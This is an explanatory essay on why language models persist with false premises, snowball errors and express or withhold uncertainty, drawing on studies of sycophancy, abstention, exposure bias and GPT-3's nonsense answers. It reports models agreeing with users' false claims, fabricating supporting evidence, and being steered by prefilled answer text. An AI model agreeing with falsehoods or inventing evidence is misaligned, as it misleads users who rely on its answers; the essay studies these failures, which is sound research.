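# Premise persistence in language models and their willingness to express uncertainty

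## What it means to persist with a premise or to admit uncertainty

Premise persistence is the tendency of a language model to keep writing as if a claim were true because the claim is already in the text, whether the user or the model wrote it. Researchers also study the related question of whether models admit uncertainty when they have reason to. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the queries people send to ChatGPT seek information or advice, and some of those queries will rest on a mistake.

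In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it is not, and supported this with the factorisation 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is really 9685.) In a separate chat without this text, GPT-4 denied that 13 is a factor of 9677, so it was able to check 13. Their interpretation, which they tested on 1,500 questions, is that GPT-4 produced the false factorisation to fit the answer it had already given.

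Nothing in the user's question was false. The model introduced the idea that 9677 has factors when it answered "no". *Commitment* here means the effect of a model's own earlier words on what it writes next. *Snowballing* means that a model makes further false claims to support an earlier false claim of its own, as with 13 × 745.

Suppose the user had asked instead, "Which two factors does 9677 have besides 1 and itself?" The question itself would then contain a false premise, that 9677 has two other factors. Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted its presupposition. The annotation guidelines of *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, give the example of someone asking whether Thomas has found out that Anna skipped school. Both "yes" and "no" accept that Anna skipped school, so someone who thinks she was in class all day has to dispute the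 presupposition.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, which researchers call the context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next: in symbols, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the context and runs the model again. (Zhang and colleagues used the simplest rule, which always takes the likeliest token.)

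The generation loop has no step for deleting tokens. Once the model has produced "No" as the first token of an answer, that token is part of the context for every later one, just as the user's question is. Chat systems mark which text came from the user and which from the model, so the two can be told apart, but the model uses both to calculate the next token.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which raises the probability the model gives to the token that really came next. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training on example answers, human preferences or rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour matches the values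 in a written constitution.

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before its answer, so it no longer has to commit to a verdict at the start. But the working becomes part of the context, and mistakes in it can affect what the model writes next. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported false claims, and they describe small errors in the working that spread through later steps and led to a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion.

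Someone other than the model can also write the beginning of its answer, which is called a prefill. This lets a researcher plant the same false claim every time instead of waiting for the model to produce one. The word is also used more loosely for whole earlier turns of a conversation. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports giving the model unfinished real conversations with people in distress to see whether it could change course midway. The company notes that this is harder than starting well, because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. With the same release, Anthropic stopped developers from prefilling the start of an answer because this had been a significant route to misuse, but developers can still supply a falsified history of complete turns.

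### Four replies to a doubtful question

Take the question about the two factors of 9677 again. A model can reply in four ways.

| Reply | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Supplies what the question asks for, with no sign of doubt | "13 and 745." |
| Hedge | Supplies an answer and marks it as uncertain | "Probably 13 and 745, but I haven't checked the multiplication." |
| Abstention | Does not supply the answer | "I don't know its factors." |
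| Pushback | Tells the user that the premise is false or meaningless | "There aren't any. 9677 is prime." |

Only the pushback rejects the premise. The hedge expresses doubt about the particular numbers but still presupposes that such numbers exist, and "I don't know its factors" does too. A model can therefore admit uncertainty while persisting with a false premise. Hedging is appropriate when the question is sound but the model has little basis for an answer.

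How useful a hedge is depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The literature does not always distinguish the four replies. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of work on abstention, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and it lists refuting the query as one way to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, uses another language model as judge and instructs it to count "I don't know", strong expressions of uncertainty and objections to the question itself as abstention. A good score could therefore come from any of three different behaviours.

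*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a different criterion. One of its judges gives a 1 to any response that challenges the false presupposition, even implicitly or by reframing the question, and a 0 to one that continues as if it were true. "I don't know its factors" would pass the first judge but probably fail this one. This difference alone can lead two papers to report opposite results on identical text.

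Pushback also varies in strength. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels individual phrases in a response rather than the response as a whole. An explicit refutation states that the claim is false, while indirect pushback softens the point, for example by calling the claim an oversimplification. Praising the claim and confirming it are separate categories, and they often appear in the same response as a correction. Across seven models, 29.4% of responses to requests for study material or academic papers contained both pushback and affirmation. The paper's experiment with 300 people suggests that such ambiguous corrections may leave the misconception in place. Counting every response that contains some pushback will therefore overstate how many users are corrected.

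### Ignorance, sycophancy and role-play

Some false statements are not caused by persistence. The clearest case is ignorance, where the model had no better answer. Researchers usually check for ignorance by asking the model about the doubtful claim separately, with a neutral prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did with the number 13.

Their example moves within two sentences from something like ignorance to something like persistence. GPT-4 may well have been unable to determine in one token whether 9677 is prime. Zhang and colleagues argue, from theoretical results about this type of model, that such questions need more steps than a single token allows. The opening "no" could then be an ordinary wrong guess. The claim about 13 × 745 is different, because GPT-4 could reject the factor when asked about it separately. A single score for the whole answer would hide this difference.

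Sycophancy is yielding to the user's opinion. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who claims to believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks, and the model answers 5. The paper's main analysis includes only problems that the model gets right under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not mistaken for deference. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards the cue, and a loss of epistemic integrity, meaning roughly independent judgement and due correction. The 9677 exchange has no such cue, because the user asked a neutral question and expressed no opinion.

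It is harder to tell whether a model is being sycophantic when the false claim is a premise of the question. A user who asks for the factors of 9677, which is prime, implies that it is composite but doesn't argue for it. A model that supplies two numbers may be deferring to the user's view, or it may only be giving the kind of answer the question calls for. Varying how strongly the user seems to believe the claim helps to distinguish these explanations. If only the presence of the claim mattered, insistence should make no difference, but Sathyanathan and colleagues found that agreement with false claims rose as the wording became more insistent. Some apparent persistence with users' premises is therefore probably sycophancy, although the study's most insistent prompts also change the task from answering a question to writing an article.

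*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that these distinctions are fairly superficial. It defines hallucination as the confident assertion of falsehoods and treats it as formally the same problem as sycophancy. In both, the agent fails to separate the real objective from a proxy that is easier to observe. The proxy is user agreement in sycophancy and fluency or confidence in hallucination. This may be right as a general account of what goes wrong, but the behaviours are not interchangeable in an experiment, because the false factorisation of 9677 still appears when the user's opinion is removed from the prompt.

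There is also some evidence from inside the models that behaviours with the same label can have separate causes. Vennemeyer and colleagues added a vector to the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of Qwen3-30B, an open model. The model then agreed with false claims more often, but its rate of flattery barely changed. Their main experiments used simple arithmetic and factual statements and concerned users' claims, so they do not show how a model's commitment to its own words relates to either behaviour.

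Role-play differs from all of these because the user asked for it. A model playing Aristotle should put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied such cases with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 personas, including Darwin. The model then answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but the probe's score for claims that the persona would have believed and that are false today rose by only 0.05.

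Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even if it does track truth, their result would not help much in telling role-play from persistence, because the 9677 exchange also looks like a false assertion by a model whose knowledge is intact, and the two cases differ in the request.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) would dispute even this limited distinction between playing a role and speaking sincerely. It describes a dialogue agent as role-play "all the way down", with no true voice underneath. The paper accepts that an assistant's confident falsehoods have different explanations, but holds that all of them can be understood as role-play, and that in some cases the agent is playing a deceptive character. This is a coherent way to avoid talk of what the model "really" believes, but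 it changes nothing for the user, who asked the model to play Aristotle in one case and wanted to know whether a number was prime in the other.

However, a request does not always show whether the user believes its premise. The prompt "Write an article, with citations, showing that vitamin C cures the common cold" could come from a debating coach who wants an exercise in advocacy, or from someone with a cold who believes the claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues use such prompts for the top two of the five levels of presupposition in their test, and count any response that agrees with a false claim as an error. The reasoning models failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims on average across all levels, and 37–70% at the top level.

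Much of that increase can be read as compliance if the writing request is a legitimate commission, or as sycophancy, meaning persistence with a premise the model could have rejected, if the request comes from the believer. We can't tell which reading is right from the prompts alone. Invented evidence is a fault on either reading, since neither the coach nor the believer asked for fiction. Around 12% of the failures read by hand contained outright fabrication, almost all of it at those two levels.

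### The default reply and the invited reply

GPT-4 gave the right answer about 13 when asked about it specifically, but few users would think to ask. They get the default reply to an ordinary request, which can be much worse than the reply to a prompt that raises the possibility of a mistake.

Anthropic built one of its honesty tests for Claude Opus 4.6 on this difference. The test asks about a made-up concept directly ("Does X exist?") and indirectly ("How is X typically applied?"), where the indirect question assumes that X exists. Anthropic counts a model as dishonest on this test if it rejects the concept when asked directly but accepts it when asked indirectly. That label goes further than the evidence, which shows only that the model had a better answer available and did not use it. This fits deference to the user, but it fits simple continuation of the question's wording equally well.

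*Pushback in a Haystack* applies the same idea to everyday requests. It puts the same false statement into a request to verify it, a student's request for study resources and a professor's request for papers. Most of the models pushed back noticeably less often on the student's and professor's requests than on the request to verify. The gap was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's verification score won't reliably predict how often it will push back in ordinary use.

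Prompts that invite doubt can also lead a model to abstain. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked a multiple-choice question whose correct option was to decline to answer. The standard prompt included that option but did not encourage it, and GPT-4 chose a wrong answer. When the prompt warned of the consequences of answering incorrectly, GPT-4 chose the correct option. Someone who saw only the second prompt and its response would overestimate how cautious the model was by default.

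Models can also make the opposite error of declining questions they are able to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that merely adding an extra option can lead models to do this, while their written reasoning still contains the correct answer. Inviting a model to express uncertainty can therefore create doubt as well as reveal doubt that its default reply left out. To tell which has happened, an experiment needs to include answerable questions with the same invitation. Otherwise, a model that declines everything could be mistaken for one that recognises its limits.

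## Why next-token training favours continuing what has been started

A base model learns by reducing a single number, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a piece of real text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the usual formula:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model assigns a probability to each token in the training text, based on the tokens before it. The token's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to reduce this total over an enormous amount of text.

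The next-token training loss has no term for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text which claims that the moon landing was a hoax and then adds that the Earth is flat. At the final word, a model that gives "flat" a high probability has a lower loss than one that favours "round" because the Earth is round.

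Next-token training rewards accuracy indirectly, because much written text is accurate. Predicting "Paris" after "The capital of France is" takes some knowledge of France, so having that knowledge lowers the loss. But the model also has to learn which texts are accurate and which aren't. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* describes the model's task as predicting which tokens are likely to come next if the text comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. When a text already contains many errors, the most likely continuation is often another error.

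### Earlier text as evidence about the source

Someone who finds an absurd claim in a pamphlet will expect more of them, and a good predictor of text should likewise assign them a higher probability. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 95% of sources are reliable and 2% of their statements are false, while the other 5% are unreliable and half of their statements are false. Before we read anything from a source, the chance that a given statement in it is false is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 4.4%.

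Now the first statement turns out to be false. Unreliable sources account for 2.5 of those 4.4 percentage points, so the chance that this source is unreliable rises from 5% to 57%. The chance that its next statement is false is then 0.57 × 0.50 + 0.43 × 0.02, or about 29%.

| False statements so far | Chance that the source is unreliable | Chance that the next statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.4% |
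| 1 | 57% | 29% |
| 2 | 97% | 49% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50% |

It takes five true statements in a row to cancel the evidence of unreliability from one false statement. An unreliable source is 25 times as likely as a reliable one to make a false statement (50% against 2%), but about half as likely to make a true one (50% against 98%).

The predictor in this example makes no mistake. It can draw a conclusion about the source only if it detects that the first statement is false. Detecting the falsehood therefore doesn't protect a model from this effect, and a model that couldn't tell whether the statement was true would be less affected.

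Ravfogel and colleagues use this reasoning to hypothesize why a probe can find a direction in a real model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, even though nobody trained the model to separate them. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that keeps track of whether the text so far is true will predict the rest of it better.

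Their evidence that falsehoods cluster is fairly thin. In a collection of 2,913 articles, annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance, but a much smaller effect than in the invented example. The labels are also an odd stand-in for false claims. Annotation of this kind records whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place can count as "false".

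The experiments are more persuasive. Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small networks on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, along the lines of "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of the sequences both attributes were right, and in the rest both were random. If ρ is the share of true sequences and there are many possible attributes, a network that knows which kind of sequence it is reading saves this many bits of loss on the second attribute:

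H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.99 the saving is only 0.08 bits, but the networks still learned to make it. They memorised the right pairs within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches a truth direction appeared, and at roughly the same time the networks began to give the right second attribute a lower probability whenever the first attribute was wrong. They still had the second fact memorised, but lowering its probability in these cases predicted the training data better. When every training sequence was true, these networks did not develop a truth direction.

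Llama-3-8B, a model that Meta trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language someone speaks. It gave the right answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences from the same set than after two true ones. They then added to its activations a vector pointing from the average false sentence towards the average true one, which tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably one of several that could produce a truth direction. A run of wrong answers is also a pattern, and language models are good at copying patterns, so some of the drop may have little to do with truth.

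This doesn't fit the question about 9677 well, because one wrong verdict about a four-digit number hardly marks a text as the work of a crank. GPT-4 went on to give factors, as a careful mathematician would after stating that a number isn't prime. Explanations in human text nearly always support the verdicts they follow. A model can learn this pattern from reliable sources, and after a wrong verdict the pattern will lead to a false explanation.

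We should be able to distinguish these causes by how far the errors spread. If a model has inferred that the text comes from an unreliable source, its answers should also get worse on unrelated questions. If it is only supplying the explanation that usually follows a verdict, the errors should be limited to the original claim. The Llama result looks like inference about the source, while the false factorisation looks like an explanation made to fit the verdict.

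### Training on real text and writing from one's own

Developers train base models with teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the real preceding text, regardless of what it would have written itself. Suppose a training text answers a question with "Yes" when the model had put most of its probability on "No". This raises the loss at that token, but the model then predicts the next token from the text with "Yes" in it, never from its own "No".

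The method is popular because it lets a modern network predict the token at every position in one pass, since the whole text is available in advance. If the model wrote its own text during training, it would have to produce the tokens one at a time.

When a model generates text, its own tokens replace the real ones it was given in training. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) explain in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake can put the model in a state unlike any from training, where it has no good basis for the next choice, so more mistakes can follow.

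Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly chooses at each token during training whether the model sees the real previous token or one it produced itself. Real tokens are more likely at first, and the model's own tokens are more likely later. When they trained a network on 75,000 images to write captions, this method raised its score on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that always saw its own tokens scored only 11.2 because it had trouble learning the task. Replacing real tokens with random words gave 29.2, so a little of the gain may have come from making the input less reliable.

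Ranzato and colleagues illustrate a flaw in scheduled sampling with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the real text still gives "walk" as the next word, so training pushes the model to write it twice. The method never shows the model how a sensible writer would continue after the mistake. Scheduled sampling is also hard to speed up because the model has to generate earlier tokens before it can train on later ones, a difficulty that *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes as inherent in the original algorithm.

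Exposure bias by itself predicts that a model will do badly after its own mistakes, but not that it will stick to them. It could instead contradict itself or produce nonsense, so premise persistence needs a further explanation. Teacher forcing guarantees that the preceding text is real, but real text can be wrong, as a flat-Earth page is. It is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a model has learned to rely on whatever it reads because it has only ever seen correct text.

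Text written by people contains few of the mistakes typical of a language model. It probably also contains few examples of writers making a mistake and retracting it a line later, because most people delete such mistakes before publishing. Retractions do appear in transcripts, forum arguments and working notes, so a model can learn to retract what it has written, but it probably has far fewer examples of this than of writers continuing what they started.

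### When a model takes its own words as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that a model treats its own earlier words as evidence about the world, when it should treat them as its own actions. They argue that this fault would remain even if the model predicted human text perfectly.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns to predict records of the expert's games, which leave out what the expert knew. The model does well as a spectator. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, sees the expert open box 1, and correctly concludes that the prize is in box 1.

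When the model has to play, it still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. That choice becomes part of the record. In every training record where box 1 was opened, the prize was in it, so the model now predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there.

Ortega and colleagues use notation from the theory of causal inference to pin down the error. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. In the expert's records,

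P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1.

When the chooser did not know θ, the correct quantity is

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2.

The "do" marks *a* as an intervention, meaning the choice did not depend on its usual causes. We can infer where the prize is from an expert's choice but not from a random one, because only the expert's choice depends on the prize's location.

The 9677 exchange, which the paper doesn't discuss, fits this description closely. A person who writes that 9677 is not prime has usually found a factor, so in human text the claim is good evidence that a factor exists. GPT-4 apparently made the claim without finding one. If the model then treats its own "not prime" as it would a mathematician's, it will continue as though a factor exists and only needs to be named.

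Another example in the paper shows how such a belief can survive evidence against it. The best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, and the model treats its own play as an expert's. Together, the play and the loss double the odds in favour of machine 3.

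In two of three simulated runs of 20 plays each, a model that drew conclusions from its own choices as well as from the payouts settled mostly on a wrong machine. In one run, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. A version that learned only from the payouts ended up mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often the fault occurs, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

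Unlike exposure bias, this fault would not go away with more data. A model that predicted the expert perfectly would still treat its own choices as if they reflected the expert's knowledge, which it lacks. The fault shrinks when the rest of the text supplies that knowledge. If a user has pasted a table of primes into the chat, for example, the model's own "not prime" should add very little evidence beyond the table.

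Chat systems mark which tokens the model wrote. A model could use these marks to discount its own words, but it has to learn to do so, and training on human text doesn't teach it that. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method in which the model acts and an expert then shows what they would have done at the same point. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the model's own action stays in the record, so the model learns what an expert would do after the model's own choices.

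The argument is theoretical. The paper opens with an imaginary conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps going back to cheeseburgers although the customer has said twice that the menu is tacos. It does not measure how much this fault affects real language models, but it predicts that the effect will be negligible in many domains and large where the text is ambiguous about what the writer knew.

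### Simulators and twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* gives a similar account. It describes a base model, together with the loop that samples tokens from it, as a simulator of the characters that appear in the text. At the start of a conversation, many characters would fit the text, and the model's probabilities reflect all of them. Each new token rules some out. The paper compares this to improvised theatre, where the performers work out who they are as the scene goes on.

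The paper's best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one before the first question. A dialogue agent has not written an object down, and each "yes" or "no" only has to agree with the answers before it. According to the paper, if the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. This shouldn't happen if the agent had fixed an object at the start.

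On this account, an agent's commitment comes from the text already written, because training on coherent text makes the agent unlikely to contradict its earlier answers. In twenty questions, some object will usually fit all of the agent's replies. In the 9677 exchange, however, the number is prime, so once the text includes the claim that it isn't, no true factorisation exists to support that claim, and a model that stays consistent has to invent a false one.

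The role-play account is weak because it can fit almost any behaviour. It can describe an agent that defends its error as playing someone stubborn or mistaken, and one that apologises and starts again as playing someone conscientious, but it gives little help in predicting which will happen. Regenerating the last reply in a game of twenty questions is a real test, though, and it supports the narrower claim that a model's words can imply it has settled on something when it hasn't.

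The paper also mentions a simple fix for the missing object. The agent could record the object in a monologue that the player can't see. A reasoning model can do this in its chain of thought.

### Do errors simply add up?

A popular calculation suggests that long answers are likely to go wrong, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. Under those assumptions, if each token has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 142 tokens in a row are right is 0.99¹⁴², or 24%.

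Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to estimate the length of task a model can finish. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete about ln s / ln p steps with a success rate of s. For p = 0.99 and s = 1/2, that is about 69 steps. They treat this calculation as an illustration, then test whether the chance of an error stays constant.

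The prompt for this simple task contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

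To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so a mistake carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new one. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so the length of the context did some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history went up, an effect they call self-conditioning.

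In this task, then, errors make further errors more likely. We would expect this from the argument about sources, because a transcript full of wrong sums is good evidence that the next sum will be wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer nearly the same explanation, that training a model to predict likely text leads it to continue an error-prone history with more errors. The larger models could continue the task for more turns, but they still showed the effect.

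Reasoning models, however, were largely unaffected by errors in the history. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes stayed accurate on a counter that only required adding 1 each turn, where the running total had failed. The paper notes that the running total requires a lookup and a two-digit addition each turn. Errors in the history probably do the most damage when the model is already close to making a mistake.

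The assumption that models never repair an error is also wrong, at least for reasoning models that have learned to backtrack. Many tokens that differ from the reference text don't need repair. For example, the calculation counts the whole answer as a failure if a model writes "a proof" where the reference text has "the proof", even though the change does no harm.

### Plans that grow firmer

Next-token training can reward a model for preparing words that it won't write for some time, because the computation at one position also feeds into predictions at later ones. If a model does prepare words this way, it might already have the outline of a justification when it writes "No", and it would then persist because it was following a plan.

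Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, looked for such plans in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked each model to make 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults. They repeated this with 69 different starting heights, always taking the most likely token. Then they tried to predict a guess from the model's activations eight tokens earlier. The fit improved as the sequence went on, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

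Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's plans get firmer as it generates more text. They attribute this to the model's own text being familiar, whereas a human prompt is slightly unfamiliar and leaves it uncertain how to continue. If so, commitment would depend partly on who wrote the text, regardless of what it says. The percentages need some caution because each regression used thousands of activation values to fit 69 numbers. A model that always picks the most likely token may also start repeating itself, which would make its later guesses easy to predict even if it had little plan.

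Their other experiment is evidence against simple lock-in. They gave the models 64 numbers from a bell curve and asked for 64 more. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but its later numbers moved towards 10. Yan and colleagues then restarted Llama with only its own 64 numbers as examples, and its first number averaged 9.4. With a true mean of 30, however, the first number after the restart overshot, and for Qwen restarting made no statistically significant difference.

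In this task, a poor start did not force the model to continue poorly. But the 64 genuine numbers stayed in the context during the first round and could have helped it recover, and no later number had to justify an earlier one. When an explanation opens with a false claim, the sentences that follow may have to justify it. Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to free text.

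### What reinforcement learning changes

The loss at the start of this argument is the one that produces a base model. Part of post-training uses it again, on example answers that people or other models have written. Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes a whole answer itself, a reward scores the result, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Ranzato and colleagues' version the loss is the expected reward with its sign reversed:

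L = −E[r(x₁, …, x_T)]

Here the model has generated the tokens x₁ to x_T. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed training on the model's own output as a cure for exposure bias. They started from a network trained by teacher forcing and gradually increased the share of words it generated itself, because a network that began by choosing at random among some 10,000 words would hardly ever produce anything worth rewarding.

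Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses removes several of the pressures towards persistence, at least in principle. Training now includes the model's own mistakes. If the reward depends on the final answer, a response that starts with an error and then corrects it will score better than one that defends the error, whereas teacher forcing never compares the two. The model can also learn that its own claim that a number is "not prime" is poor evidence, because answers that rely on it will often be wrong.

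All of this depends on the reward. Ranzato and colleagues rewarded overlap with a reference text, which measures truth no better than the original loss does. Rewarding correct answers can encourage guessing, and rewarding users' approval can favour agreement with their mistakes. Training also starts from a base model that already tends to continue what has been started, and it changes that tendency only in the situations the reward covers. This may be why errors in the history did little harm to the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' sums, where each step has a checkable answer, while the reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested still left many of their users' false claims unchallenged.

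## Nonsense questions, from GPT-3 in 2020 to the models of 2026

GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to its first outside users in 2020, was a base model, so its answers to senseless questions show fairly directly what next-token training produces. Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access, tested how close it came to passing a Turing test, in which a judge asks questions and tries to tell a machine from a person. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, he reports that GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It also answered that his foot has two eyes, and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each.

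GPT-3 also answered questions that contained invented words. It stated that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." When Lacker asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. After one series of nonsense questions, he asked whether it understood them, and it replied that it did.

Lacker had used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering, five factual questions with full-sentence answers. Every question in that prompt is answered, so "The sun has one eye" is a more likely continuation than an objection. He also asked several nonsense questions in a row, and GPT-3's earlier answers stayed in the context. Once the transcript said that a foot has two eyes, another nonsensical answer was likely to follow. Lacker warned that GPT-3 could behave very differently with another prompt, and a researcher at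 OpenAI soon produced such a prompt.

### Letting the model say "yo be real"

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied to Lacker on Twitter that everything depended on the text before the conversation. He wrote that GPT-3 was "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do" rather than trying to be right. He added a prelude describing a brilliant AI that answers a human's normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, with two nonsense questions as examples. GPT-3 then began to reject Lacker's questions.

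Arram Sabeti, who recounts this in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, was surprised that it worked. Cammarata told him that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti looked at the token probabilities. For the question about bonks in a quoit, GPT-3's most likely first token was "yo", at 35.9%, and the second most likely was "A", at 17.5%. When Sabeti prefilled the "A", GPT-3 continued with "A quoit has two bonks," answering a question it would otherwise have rejected.

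For a larger test, Sabeti wrote a prompt with 13 worked examples, five of them nonsense, and always took the most likely token. He removed each question before adding the next so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, as they may have in Lacker's session.

| Kind of question | Asked | Called nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 | 0 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 10 | 2 |
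| Sensible questions about physically impossible things | 6 | 0 |
| Sensible questions with unknowable answers | 10 | 5 |
| Nonsense | 15 | 14 |

The only nonsense question GPT-3 accepted was how to calculate the volume of a square, and it gave the formula for the area. Sabeti points out that people make this mistake too. GPT-3 accepted 29 of the 36 sensible questions but didn't always answer them well. For example, it said that a person can walk to Mars.

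The score of 29 would have been 28 with Sabeti's original prompt. When he first asked how a computer hard drive works, GPT-3 replied "yo be real". He noticed that both of the examples beginning with "How" in his prompt were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and how a radio works, and asked again. GPT-3 then answered correctly, and he counted the question as a success.

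Sabeti then rewrote some of the nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected "How do you spackle a wall?", which resembled the prompt's question about how to "sporkle a morgle". It also rejected three questions about rainbows in Hawaii, apparently because the prompt included a nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii. It called six of the eight rewrites nonsense, which shows that it was partly matching words. Sabeti left the rewrites out of his totals. He had chosen them to provoke errors, so six in eight is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 would reject ordinary questions.

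But matching words with the examples can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3 rejected a question about how many kidneys a pencil has and accepted the same question about a cow, though neither resembled anything in the prompt. It likewise distinguished between questions about how many eyes a foot has and how many a chicken has.

The unknowable questions exposed a different problem. The prompt offered only an answer or "yo be real", which left no good way to mark a question as sensible but beyond the model's knowledge. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked for Larry Page's Gmail password and when asked what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar, but it predicted that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055. Sabeti suggested testing whether a model could learn to distinguish questions it can't answer from nonsense.

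### Nonsense, or only unusual?

The argument returned in June 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published an article in *The Economist* on whether such models are conscious. He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, including one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. Its straight answers convinced them that there was a "mind-boggling hollowness hidden just beneath its flashy surface". (The Channel was an unlucky choice, because in 2015 a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly all the way across, through the tunnel.)

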